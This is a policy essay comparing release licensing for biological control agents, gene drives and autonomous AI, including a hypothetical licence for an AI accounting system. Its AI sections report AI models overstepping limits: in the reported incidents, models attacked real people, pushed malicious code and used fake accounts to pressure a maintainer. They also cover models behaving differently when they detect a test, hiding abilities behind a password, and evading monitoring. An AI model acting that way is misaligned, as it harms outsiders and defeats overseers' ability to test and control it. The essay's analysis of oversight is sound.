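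The last row uses a 0.4 per cent chance of harm because that is the share of past agents that Hinz and colleagues thought could reduce native plant populations. A regulator who trusts that figure has little reason to demand five more years of tests for an ordinary agent. But the figure describes agents that had already passed whatever screening existed at the time, and weak monitoring may make it too low. The estimate should be higher for an insect that feeds on close relatives of a rare plant.

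Short tests aimed at a specific doubt are much easier to justify. In 1995 Australia released a sap-sucking bug to control lantana, and it then attacked fiddlewood, a popular garden tree. Later surveys in Mexico, where the bug comes from, found it living on fiddlewood at low density. Hinz and colleagues think an earlier survey would probably have led researchers to test the tree and predict the attack. Such a survey might take a season or two.

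If the extra years produce no new information, *c* is zero and the delay in the first example loses about $25 million. The starthistle weevil's long wait was fairly close to this case. After the petition, researchers ran two more open-field experiments, which only confirmed that the weevil ignored safflower. The evidence that American regulators are too slow is therefore stronger than the evidence that they demand too much proof. A deadline like Australia's would address the slowness without requiring APHIS to accept a riskier insect.

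## Gene drives: adapting the approval process

Extra tests help a regulator most when scientists can run them before the organism is released. That is harder with a gene drive, a genetic element passed to more than the usual half of an animal's offspring, because a drive released in a small field trial could eventually spread as far as it would after a full release. Developers and their advisers treated biological control as a precedent and borrowed much of its approval process. As of late 2026, no developer appears to have applied to release a gene drive organism into the wild, so no regulator has yet used the adapted process on a real case.

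### How a drive spreads

A mosquito has two copies of most genes and passes one at random to each of its offspring. An ordinary introduced gene therefore reaches half the offspring of a mosquito that carries one copy. A typical engineered drive makes an enzyme that cuts the matching chromosome in the cells that produce eggs and sperm. The cell usually repairs the cut by copying the drive into the gap, and the mosquito then passes the drive to nearly all its offspring.

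Suppose the drive makes up 1 per cent of the copies of a gene in a population. Mosquitoes mate at random, the drive does them no harm, and a mosquito with one copy passes it to 95 per cent of its young. If *q* is the drive's share in one generation, its share in the next is:

*q*² + 2*q*(1 − *q*) × 0.95

The first term comes from mosquitoes with two copies, which always pass the drive on, and the second from mosquitoes with one.

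| Generation | Drive's share of gene copies | Mosquitoes carrying the drive | Share of an ordinary gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| 2 | 4% | 7% | 1% |
| 4 | 12% | 23% | 1% |
| 6 | 37% | 61% | 1% |
| 8 | 80% | 96% | 1% |
| 10 | 99% | Almost 100% | 1% |

While the drive is rare, its share nearly doubles each generation, so it can spread even if it harms its carriers. If carriers left 40 per cent fewer surviving young, the share would still grow by a factor of about 1.14 (1.9 × 0.6) each generation. Natural selection would quickly remove an ordinary gene that caused the same harm.

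A gene drive can either reduce the number of mosquitoes, for example by making females sterile (suppression), or spread a gene that stops them from transmitting malaria (replacement). *Meeting Report on the Symposium "Evolutionary Applications"* summarises a talk by Austin Burt of Imperial College London about a suppression drive that worked in caged *Anopheles gambiae*, one of Africa's main malaria mosquitoes. The drive reached every mosquito within 7 to 11 generations, and the populations collapsed. It would spread more slowly in the wild, where mosquitoes mostly mate close to home.

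### Drives that persist and drives that fade

The drive in the example is a low-threshold drive, which can spread from a very small release. A high-threshold drive spreads only if carriers initially make up more than a certain share of the population, such as half. If carriers fly into the next district and make up 5 per cent of the mosquitoes there, the drive dies out in that district. Other designs are meant to fade everywhere. In one, the drive depends on a second gene that mosquitoes inherit at the ordinary rate, and the drive stops spreading as that gene becomes scarce.

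Regulators would find drives that fade or stay local much easier to approve, because stopping the releases would eventually end the experiment. But these drives need larger or repeated releases. Sterile males already have this drawback, since they last only one generation. *Population replacement gene drive characteristics for malaria elimination*, a modelling study, describes releases of modified sterile males as effective but, for this reason, expensive.

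Malaria developers are concentrating on low-threshold drives, according to *A target product profile for a rapid diagnostic test*, a 2026 paper on monitoring. This makes sense if the aim is to reach mosquitoes across rural Africa without treating every village, but it also means that the designs with the greatest potential against malaria are the hardest to test safely.

### What developers borrowed from biological control

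A gene drive resembles a classical biological control agent in the ways that matter most to a regulator. Both are released deliberately, usually for public benefit, and then spread by themselves and are hard to recall. A genetically modified crop is a weaker precedent because farmers usually have to sow it again each season.

The most obvious practice to adopt from biological control is phased testing, which takes an organism from a sealed laboratory to cages and then to the field. Host-range testing can also be adapted, but regulators would assess which species can acquire the drive by mating instead of what the organism can eat. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warn that modified organisms may breed with related wild species. Wapshere's method of testing the closest relatives first suits this problem well, because a drive cannot pass by mating to a species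 too distant to interbreed. The method does not cover indirect effects, such as those on animals that eat mosquitoes.

Developers also borrowed the risk dossier and the idea of notifying neighbours, but they cannot simply follow ISPM 3, because it excludes living modified organisms. Those organisms fall under the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty attached to the Convention on Biological Diversity. If a government that has joined the Protocol learns that released organisms may cross a border and do significant harm, it must notify the countries that could be affected, but they cannot veto the release.

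### The testing pathway from 2016 to 2021

The National Academies' *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016) recommended phased testing. It distinguished containment, which uses physical barriers, from confinement, which relies on biological methods or ecological conditions, such as a winter cold enough to kill a released tropical mosquito.

The academies' press release, *Gene Drive-Modified Organisms Are Not Ready to Be Released Into Environment* (2016), called for a robust ecological risk assessment before each field test. Nobody had completed one for a gene drive organism by May 2016. The Nature Institute points out that the Gates Foundation, a major funder of gene drive research against malaria, helped pay for the review. The committee still concluded that the technology was not ready for release.

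Two years later, *Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool* (James, Collins and colleagues, 2018) applied phased testing to low-threshold drives in African malaria mosquitoes. In ordinary phased testing, a small outdoor trial provides safety evidence for a larger one. The working group instead put the main safety decision at the end of laboratory testing, as regulators do for biological control agents. Because even the first outdoor release may be permanent, most of the safety evidence has to exist before it.

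In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) published a second edition of its guidance on testing genetically modified mosquitoes, which covers gene drives more fully than the 2014 edition. It describes four phases: laboratory work, small confined trials, larger open trials, and monitoring after deployment. It also gives advice on safety, regulation, ethics and public engagement. The guidance does not bind governments, and each country's regulator still makes its own decision.

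### When a small trial is a full release

Phased testing works best if a programme can stop after a bad result. If a team in the example above found a problem in generation 4, the drive would already be in almost a quarter of the mosquitoes. Four generations later, it would be in nearly all of them.

An isolated island offers some confinement, but an insect can leave by flying or in cargo, as the cactus moth shows. A developer can also start by releasing mosquitoes that don't carry a drive, which shows how well laboratory-reared mosquitoes survive and how far they fly, but not how a drive would behave.

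*Considerations for first field trials of low-threshold gene drive*, a 2024 paper that draws on trials of biological control agents, sets out the steps needed for a gene drive to reduce malaria: mosquitoes inherit the drive, the drive spreads and carries a useful trait with it, the mosquitoes transmit less malaria, and fewer people fall ill. A first trial could measure only the spread or follow the whole sequence.

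A trial that measures only the gene drive's spread is simpler, but villagers might end up with a permanent change to their mosquitoes and no evidence that it protects them. A trial that measures illness needs comparison villages without the drive, but the drive may reach those villages before the trial ends. The paper also discusses adaptive trials, in which researchers adjust the plan as results come in, for example by changing how many mosquitoes they release or how long they collect data. However, they might not be able to withdraw the drive.

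### Resistance and evolution

The drive's own mechanism can also produce resistance. Sometimes a cell repairs the cut without copying the drive, which can leave an altered stretch of DNA that the enzyme no longer recognises. If the drive harms mosquitoes, those with the altered DNA have more offspring, so resistance spreads.

Cage experiments may be too small to reveal resistance to a gene drive. If one offspring in 100,000 inherits a resistant copy of the target gene, an experiment with 600 mosquitoes over ten generations would probably produce none, but a wild population of ten million would produce about 100 in every generation. Developers try to reduce resistance by aiming the drive's enzyme at a stretch of DNA that cannot change without the mosquito losing an essential function.

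A replacement drive could fail in other ways. The malaria parasite might evolve to survive the gene meant to stop it, or that gene might mutate and stop working while the drive continued to spread. In either case, the population would carry a permanent modification with no benefit. Biological control agents evolve too, as the saltcedar beetles did when they adapted to shorter days, but testers do not usually have to consider whether an insect will lose the trait that makes it useful.

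Scientists have proposed releasing a second gene drive to overwrite a faulty one. The second drive would be just as hard to recall, so a regulator should not treat it as a safety plan until someone has tested it as thoroughly as the first.

Gene drive mosquitoes should be easier to monitor than most weed agents in one respect, because a laboratory can identify the drive from a mosquito's DNA. The 2026 paper on monitoring sets out requirements for a rapid test of a drive's presence and frequency. But detecting the drive does not show whether it has done harm. *Post-release monitoring pathway for the deployment of gene drive-modified mosquitoes* (Ogoyi, Njagi and colleagues, 2024) examined what regulators might require after a release in Africa, and noted that nobody had direct experience of assessing such a release.

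### Several countries and many villages

Burkina Faso, where the research consortium Target Malaria worked until 2025, borders six countries. A successful low-threshold drive released there could reach several of them, and each might have different laws and a different view of the risk.

These neighbours would be in a better position than Mexico was with the cactus moth, because they also have malaria and would share the benefits if the drive worked. A government considering a release would therefore have less reason to approve one whose risks to them outweighed the benefits, but they could still reasonably object that nobody had asked them. The African Union or a regional body could coordinate a joint assessment without giving every country a veto.

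Developers have also asked villages for their agreement, which goes further than the usual public comment period. This is appropriate because residents of a trial site live among the released mosquitoes and may be bitten by their descendants. Seeking consent village by village makes sense in a trial without a drive, since the modified gene should disappear after the releases stop.

A low-threshold drive affects people far beyond the village where it is first released. If 500 villagers agree and 50,000 people in the surrounding district are never asked, the villagers have in effect decided for everyone. Asking the whole district would be fairer, but the consultation would take years and have no obvious boundary. Auckland Council's local veto for iwi has a similar weakness. People also can't usefully withdraw their consent once the drive has spread.

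### What governments agreed in 2018 and afterwards

The members of the Convention on Biological Diversity dealt with gene drives in decision 14/19, which they adopted on 29 November 2018. It calls on governments to take a precautionary approach and to "only consider introducing organisms containing engineered gene drives into the environment" when:

- someone has carried out scientifically sound risk assessments, case by case;
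- measures are in place to avoid or minimise potential harm, as appropriate; and
- where appropriate, the consent or "approval and involvement" of potentially affected indigenous peoples and local communities is "sought or obtained", in line with national circumstances and law.

These conditions explicitly cover experimental releases, so a government should not exempt a field trial for being small. The burden of proof falls mainly on whoever wants the release. But the wording on consent is weak, because a government that asks a community, is refused and goes ahead can still say that it *sought* consent. The decision is also not enforceable.

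The Cartagena Protocol already had a general method for assessing modified organisms. An assessor identifies new traits that might do harm, estimates how likely and how serious the harm would be, and advises whether the overall risk is acceptable or manageable. In 2024 the Protocol's members considered additional voluntary guidance on applying this method to gene drives. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *CBD COP 16 Outcome statement* (2024) praised the guidance for allowing assessors to consider benefits, including less disease, as well as risks. This matters for malaria because an assessment confined to ecological harm would leave out any lives saved.

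Since then, governments have argued mostly about synthetic biology as a whole, which includes gene drives. Third World Network, a campaign group that wants stricter controls, points out that decision 14/19 also called for regular monitoring and assessment of new technologies. It says some participants tried to end that process in 2024, though an expert group continued the work on a smaller scale.

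The next dispute was about a plan to build countries' capacity in synthetic biology. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research's *CBD SBSTTA 28 Position Paper on Synthetic Biology* (2026) called on governments to strengthen and adopt the plan, because many countries lack the means to explore what the technology could do. Third World Network's *Assessment and regulatory capacity* (2026) called for the plan to focus on assessing and regulating the technology. A country that hosts a trial needs both kinds of expertise, but it would be unwise to build the laboratories before training the regulators.

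The Convention's scientific advisers could not settle the matter in Nairobi in August 2026. Their draft decision, SBSTTA's *Synthetic biology* (2026), still had brackets marking as unresolved the word "voluntary" and the choice between adopting the plan and merely taking note of it. Governments then reached decisions on synthetic biology and on risk assessment at a conference in Yerevan that ended on 31 October. The CBD Secretariat's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) announces both decisions but does not give their terms.

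### Burkina Faso stops Target Malaria

Target Malaria had worked in Burkina Faso since 2012 and planned to move towards gene drives in stages. In 2025 it asked to release male mosquitoes that father mostly sons but carry no gene drive. According to Target Malaria (2025), the national biosafety agency authorised the release on 11 July, the environmental assessment agency gave a favourable opinion on 15 July, and a health research ethics committee also approved it. The villages at the field sites agreed.

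According to *After 'humiliating' raid, Burkina Faso halts 'gene drive' project to fight malaria* (Kupferschmidt, 2025), researchers released about 16,000 of these mosquitoes in the village of Souroukoudingan on 11 August. A week later the authorities told the team to suspend its work, and on 22 August the research ministry ended the whole project. The ministry supervised the biosafety agency that had authorised the release six weeks earlier.

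The reasons are disputed. APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* (2025) reports that a Burkinabè coalition that monitors biotechnology had strongly criticised the release. AFP's *Burkina stops Gates Foundation's anti-malaria campaign* (2025) describes Target Malaria as the latest non-governmental organisation to come under pressure from the country's military rulers. Both explanations could be true, but neither is evidence that the mosquitoes were dangerous.

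Target Malaria had its permits and the villages' agreement, but the government still halted the project when it changed its mind. Officials sealed the buildings that held the modified mosquitoes and said they would destroy the remaining samples. They could realistically end this experiment because the mosquitoes outdoors carried no drive. If a low-threshold drive had been spreading for a year, sealing a laboratory would have achieved very little, and a new government could not have reversed the decision to release it.

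### A moratorium fails by one vote

Two months later, members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) voted to adopt a policy on synthetic biology at its congress in Abu Dhabi. The members include governments, campaign groups and indigenous peoples' organisations. The policy covers uses in conservation, and also those in medicine, farming or industry that could affect nature, according to IUCN (2025). Revive & Restore's *Innovation Wins* (2025) puts support for the policy at 88 per cent. Revive & Restore promotes genetic tools for conservation and welcomed the result.

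Members also considered a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species. One version of the motion, IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025), offered "precautionary deferment" as a softer alternative. The moratorium lost by one vote, according to GMWatch's *IUCN votes on gene editing in conservation* (2025), which called the outcome a defeat for nature. Together, the two results suggest that many members wanted rules for the technology but disagreed about allowing releases in the meantime. IUCN votes do not bind governments, so a country could still have approved a gene drive if the moratorium had passed.

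### The cost of waiting and the cost of being wrong

Supporters' best argument is the death toll from malaria, which killed an estimated 597,000 people in 2023, over 95 per cent of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Progress against the disease has stalled as mosquitoes become resistant to insecticides and parasites to drugs. If a drive could prevent even a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 60,000 more deaths. Slow approval of a weed agent rarely does comparable harm. A drive could also protect people in remote places that health workers seldom reach with nets or medicine.

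Opponents reply that nobody has demonstrated these benefits. Third World Network (2026) complains that commercial and vested interests keep making unverified claims for synthetic biology. As with a weed agent, delay does no harm if the drive would not have worked. Opponents can also argue that money spent on nets, drugs and vaccines saves lives now, without committing several countries to something they cannot undo.

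Gene drives have no field record, so the safety record of biological control does not settle this argument. A low-threshold drive that spreads through only one mosquito species might well be safer than a beetle with a broad diet, but a regulator would have to judge that from laboratory work, models and field studies of ordinary mosquitoes.

Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* argues that countries need evidence before they can weigh the benefits against the risks. Trials of modified mosquitoes without a gene drive can provide some of that evidence, so the halt to such trials in Burkina Faso was a loss even for people who are undecided about gene drives. The rest may require an irreversible release of gene-drive mosquitoes.

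Work continues in Tanzania, where in June 2026 Dickson Lwetoijera of the Ifakara Health Institute described a project to modify mosquitoes so that they cannot transmit malaria. The headline of allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026) overstates its report, since the researchers called the technology promising but announced no release. In November the news site SciDev.Net described gene drive research as "nearing Africa" in *Malaria control* (2026). The first government to receive an application will have plenty of international guidance, but must decide for itself how much evidence is enough and whether its neighbours have to agree.

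## Autonomous AI: what a release licence could and could not do

Regulators know what counts as releasing a gene drive, but it is less clear what counts as releasing an autonomous AI system. Such a system pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction, for example by reading email, writing and running programs, and paying bills. In December 2026 members of the US Congress were promoting three bills that would let the government block dangerous AI models, one of which would require a licence before release. Biological control offers a template for such a licence, but how well it fits depends on what the developer does with the system.

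### Three kinds of release

The core of an AI system is a model, which consists mainly of its weights, a large set of numbers produced by training. A developer can keep the weights on its own computers and let customers use the model over the internet. Every request then passes through those computers, so the developer can record it, limit it or block it. This makes a hosted system easier to govern than a released insect, because nobody can record what each insect eats.

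Giving a hosted system broad permissions is a separate step. If a company lets the system pay suppliers and delete records, shutting the system down will prevent further mistakes but will not bring back the money or the records.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had to stop a hosted system in July 2026. It had given several models a cybersecurity exercise, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the AI systems took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and no real-world harm resulted. But the activity had been going on for some time before somebody noticed unusual data leaving the network, so how soon people can shut a system down depends on how quickly monitoring detects a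 problem.

A developer can also publish the weights as "open weights". Anyone can then download and run them, and the developer cannot take them back. This is the closest equivalent to releasing a biological control agent. Weights do not reproduce, and somebody has to copy them and run them on suitable computers, though people also helped the tamarisk beetles spread.

People can alter open weights as well. One safeguard is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. AISI reported in October 2026 that this worked well for open-weight models of proteins, but that fine-tuning (further training by a user who has downloaded the model) might remove the protection.

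| Act | What stopping it achieves | Closest case in biological control |
|---|---|---|
| Offering a hosted system | Ends its use | A greenhouse predator that cannot survive outdoors |
| Giving a hosted system wide permissions | Prevents further actions but does not undo earlier ones | A field-cage trial from which some insects have escaped |
| Publishing open weights | Ends only the official downloads | A weevil that has established in the wild |

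These parallels are inferences from how each thing spreads and whether anyone can stop it. In *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for an American AI licence, Salvador relies mainly on aircraft certification. An airline can ground a faulty plane, so the comparison suits hosted systems, which a provider can shut down, better than open weights.

A hosted model can be stolen, and it is then as hard to recall as a published one. Salvador points out that a model's weights are a single computer file, and that whoever steals it gains almost everything the developer spent hundreds of millions of dollars to create. A licence for a hosted system therefore has to cover security too, much as a quarantine laboratory needs sealed doors.

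### What lawmakers have proposed

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the three American bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department. They differ in who tests the models and what the government can demand.

| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over release | Approval required first | Government can block dangerous models | Models must meet government standards; government can block them |
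| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |

The MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December 2026, is the closest to a release permit. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, partly because its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before it sold them.

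Celeste Maloy, a Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, said companies should "show they've done their homework" before wide use (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That puts the burden of proof on the developer. The bill's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months.

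The developer Anthropic has suggested a rule that puts more of the burden on the government. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft under which officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

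Suppose testers find that a model sometimes conceals its actions, but cannot tell whether this could lead to a disaster. A licensing law would normally block the model's release until the developer resolved the doubt. Anthropic's draft would probably allow the release, because nobody could show that the danger was imminent. New Zealand's minimum standards are similarly limited because they apply only to likely harm.

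None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. This is a change for the FRONTIER Act. Its original version was meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A strict state could make a developer block the state's residents from a hosted system. It could do much less about open weights published in another state, just as Michigan cannot keep out insects that its neighbours release.

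The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, does not require a licence for general-purpose models. The developer of a model that poses a "systemic risk" must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can later tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a developer that refuses. Withdrawal is a realistic remedy for a hosted system, but it comes too late for open weights unless the Commission acts before many people have downloaded them.

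### A licence for an imagined system

Suppose a company wants to offer Ledger, an imaginary hosted system that keeps small firms' accounts, orders their supplies and pays their bills. The licence below is an illustration and is not before any legislature. It combines parts of the biological control regimes with some of Salvador's ideas.

| Part of the licence | Terms for Ledger |
|---|---|
| Unit of approval | One version of the model, with a fixed list of tools, permissions and safeguards |
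| Applicant's dossier | Every test result, including failures and abandoned tests; all known incidents; access for the regulator to run its own tests |
| Minimum standards | Refusal unless it is highly improbable that Ledger would attack outsiders, disable its monitoring, copy itself elsewhere or help someone build a weapon of mass killing |
| Remaining harms | Benefits must outweigh them |
| Public objection | 30 working days for submissions; any objector can require a hearing |
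| Conditions | 500 customers for the first 30 days; a person must approve large payments |
| Monitoring | Regulator can read the logs directly; developer reports serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Revocation | Any attempt to attack an outsider suspends the licence; developer must be able to shut Ledger down within an hour |
| Liability | Developer pays for unauthorised harm to outsiders, even though the regulator approved Ledger |

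Each approval has to be narrow because the same model can be harmless with one set of tools and dangerous with another. APHIS similarly assessed a third strain of the knotweed psyllid separately from the two it had approved. In Salvador's design, each approved model would have a card listing the conditions under which the developer may use it, and any other use would be illegal.

The minimum standards are based on New Zealand's idea that no benefit can outweigh certain harms, but the test is stricter. A 2 per cent chance that Ledger would help someone kill thousands of people is not "likely", yet few people would accept it. The stricter wording, "highly improbable", comes from New Zealand's rapid assessment route. The dossier covers abandoned tests because the safety record of biological control leaves out many of the agents that failed.

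A hearing gives people outside the industry a way to challenge the developer's evidence. Suppliers whose computers Ledger would contact might object, as might bookkeepers who expect to lose work. The regulator would weigh the bookkeepers' losses but could not refuse the licence because of them alone. It might have to hear some evidence in private, since a detailed account of how testers misused a model could teach others to do it. Objectors would then have to trust an expert they had not chosen.

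New Zealand's limit of 100 working days is almost five months. That is a large part of a model's commercial life if, as Salvador says, newer models overtake the best ones every year. A regulator could shorten the process by letting systems with few permissions skip the hearing, and by starting the hearing while tests are still running.

The limit of 500 customers reduces the damage from a mistake and can also reveal problems that testing missed. Suppose Ledger does something seriously harmful once in every 50,000 tasks, on average. A test of 3,000 tasks would have only about a 6 per cent chance of revealing this. Five hundred customers giving Ledger 20 tasks a day would produce 300,000 tasks in 30 days, and about six harmful actions. If the company had started with 100,000 customers, there would be about 40 harmful actions a day.

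Someone still has to notice those six actions, and each one may hurt somebody. But the regulator can learn from a small release of Ledger and then stop it. The regulator can learn just as much from a small release of a low-threshold gene drive, but by then the release may be permanent. Being able to stop after a small release is the greatest advantage hosted AI has over a released organism, and a licence that allowed an immediate worldwide launch would give it up.

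Revocation works only if the developer can still carry it out, so regulators would be wise to test that ability before they need it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill from July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that the bill would also authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models.

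If the company wanted to publish Ledger's weights instead, most of these terms would be useless. The company could not limit the number of customers, read the logs or make a person approve payments. Revoking the licence would stop only the official downloads, much as cancelling the tamarisk beetle permits did not stop the released beetles from spreading. The regulator would have to ask, as New Zealand does before a full release, whether the model was acceptable with no controls. It would need to test the model with its safeguards removed and with the best tools available, because some people would use it that way.

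The liability rule is the opposite of Australia's liability bar, which protected a public research agency acting for others' benefit, whereas Ledger's developer would keep the profits. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A strict rule could keep small companies out of the market, since one large claim might ruin them. Compulsory insurance would reduce that problem, although insurers have little past data for setting premiums.

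### No host range

Testers of a weevil can start with the target weed's closest relatives, but testers of Ledger have no equivalent way to tell which tasks it might handle unsafely. A model that is safe with invoices could be unsafe with contracts, and testers have no family tree for judging how similar the two tasks are.

Salvador considers this one of the most serious obstacles to licensing. An aviation regulator can list the ways a plane might crash and write a requirement for each, such as giving the cabin crew a way into the cockpit in case the pilots collapse. AI developers and regulators have had much less time to learn what can go wrong, so any list will probably omit something. Several small failures that look manageable separately may also combine to cause harm. Different uses need different lists, because a model that only answers questions presents fewer risks than one a company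 uses internally to write its software.

Numerical limits are hard to set for the same reason. American rules for commercial space launches set such a limit, at 0.0001 expected casualties. In *An FDA for AI?*, which Salvador quotes, Carpenter and Ezell describe an "inapposite mapping" between AI and the "large samples and well-defined risks" on which approval regulation normally depends. A drug regulator can compare a new medicine with decades of data on earlier ones, but nobody has comparable data on autonomous AI systems.

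Regulators already license things without a complete list of harms. New Zealand's rules, for example, allow generalist predators. A regulator can limit what an AI system can reach instead of trying to list everything it might do. If Ledger has no access to a firm's building controls, testers don't need to work out how it might misuse them. In Delfosse's terms, this reduces exposure but leaves the hazard unresolved.

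That reply is much weaker for open weights, because users choose the tools. It is also limited for hosted systems, since a customer can misuse a harmless tool. For example, Ledger could help a fraudster write convincing invoices without exceeding its permissions. The licence could require the developer to check who its customers are and cut off those who break the rules, but the customer should also be responsible for deliberate misuse. Biological control offers little guidance on how to divide the blame, because an insect has no customers.

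### When a system recognises the test

An AI system, like a caged insect, can behave differently in a test, but an AI system may do so because it has detected that it is being tested. Good behaviour in the laboratory may then be weak evidence of how it will behave with real customers.

AISI's incident in July shows that the problem can also occur in reverse. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs.

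AISI then repeated the exercise in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often concluded that the people it was targeting were part of the test, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results.

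Even if the model attacked only because it thought nobody was real, the test is evidence about its conduct in ordinary use, because a system that decides on poor grounds that people are not real could make the same mistake at work. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) adds that such findings matter beyond testing because people increasingly give models long tasks without supervising them.

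Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because the models were trained better or because they recognised the test. If insects refuse a plant, an entomologist can check that they are healthy and hungry by offering them their usual host. Testers have no equally reliable way to check that a model did not recognise a test.

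A regulator can respond by counting a bad result heavily against the applicant and a good result only slightly in its favour. It can also keep some of its tests secret and compare a system's conduct in tests with the logs of its real work. The first 30 days of Ledger's licence would allow this comparison. For open weights, the comparison would come too late, so uncertainty about the tests is a much stronger reason to refuse a licence.

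### A model that changes after approval

Saltcedar beetles took about two years to adapt to shorter days, but a developer can change an AI model in an afternoon. The developer might retrain the model to fix a security flaw, connect it to a new tool or switch off a safeguard that annoys customers. A model can also become more capable without any change to its weights, when someone finds a better way to use it.

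If every change needed a new licence, developers would be slow to fix dangerous faults. Salvador therefore suggests that developers notify the regulator when they retrain a model for safety, and that the regulator repeat a sample of the tests while the model stays in use. Larger changes would need more testing. The regulator would also test the model periodically with the latest methods, to check whether new techniques had made it more dangerous.

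The regulator could reasonably let Ledger's developer remove permissions or add safeguards immediately and report the change afterwards, but it should require approval before the developer adds permissions. This rule would not settle every case, because retraining a model to fix one fault can create another.

Regulators also need to know that the model in use is the one they tested. Salvador warns that a company could obtain approval for one model and then run another, or could train a model to hide its abilities unless someone enters a password. He compares this with Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions during laboratory tests. Inspectors could take a digital fingerprint of the approved weights and compare it with the fingerprint of the file the developer is running. This would detect a substituted model, but not hidden abilities that the approved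 model already had.

### Who holds the evidence

Anyone can find a plant that a weevil has damaged in a field, but most of the evidence of what a hosted AI system has done is on the developer's computers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups complained to the Senate that people outside the companies, including members of Congress, cannot really tell how capable the models are.

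Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows the value and limits of a developer's logs. In four tests, separate from AISI's, Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were misconfigured. Anthropic found three of the incidents after searching about 141,000 records, and disclosed them on 30 July.

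That search missed some records. In August, staff preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator, found a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other cases as serious. No field survey of a biological control agent could be so thorough. But the records of the fourth incident had existed for about seven months before anyone recognised it, and nobody outside the company could have searched for it.

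Companies may also be slow to tell governments what they know. The campaign groups accused AI companies of not being fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. The 72-hour deadline in Ledger's licence would not solve this by itself. If the deadline ran from discovery, a company could avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them, so the licence would also have to require regular searches of the logs.

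The SAFE AI Act would put evaluators inside the companies, which would make concealment harder. Schiff, who wrote the MONITOR Act, also favoured putting independent monitors there in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). Under Anthropic's draft bill, developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. That condition is necessary but probably not sufficient, since an evaluator who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

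Salvador adds protection for whistleblowers, pointing out that regulators learned of Volkswagen's devices when an employee ignored his supervisors' instructions. He also cites an argument by Carpenter and Ezell that drug companies have a strong reason to behave well because they will need approval for their next product. The same should be true of AI developers, unless one expects a single model to be so valuable that its next application does not matter.

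Ledger's logs would contain the bank details and correspondence of thousands of firms, so a regulator that could read everything would become an attractive target for thieves. To reduce that risk, the regulator could ask for most records without names and open the full version only after a suspicious event.

### Copies, competitors and other countries

APHIS took nine years to assess the garlic mustard weevil. People could copy a popular set of open weights around the world in a day. A review that began after publication would be too slow, so the decision has to come before release, as it does for insects. The developer of a hosted system, however, controls how many copies run at once, so a licence can set a maximum that rises as evidence accumulates.

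An AI company that spends another year testing a model might lose its market to a rival, which rarely happens to a public agency testing a weevil. A licence removes part of this pressure because every company in the country has to wait. But it also gives companies a reason to use new models privately while they wait for permission to sell them. Salvador regards secret internal use as one of the hardest violations to detect. A law that covers only sales would miss some of the risk, because an internal system with an internet connection can still reach the outside world.

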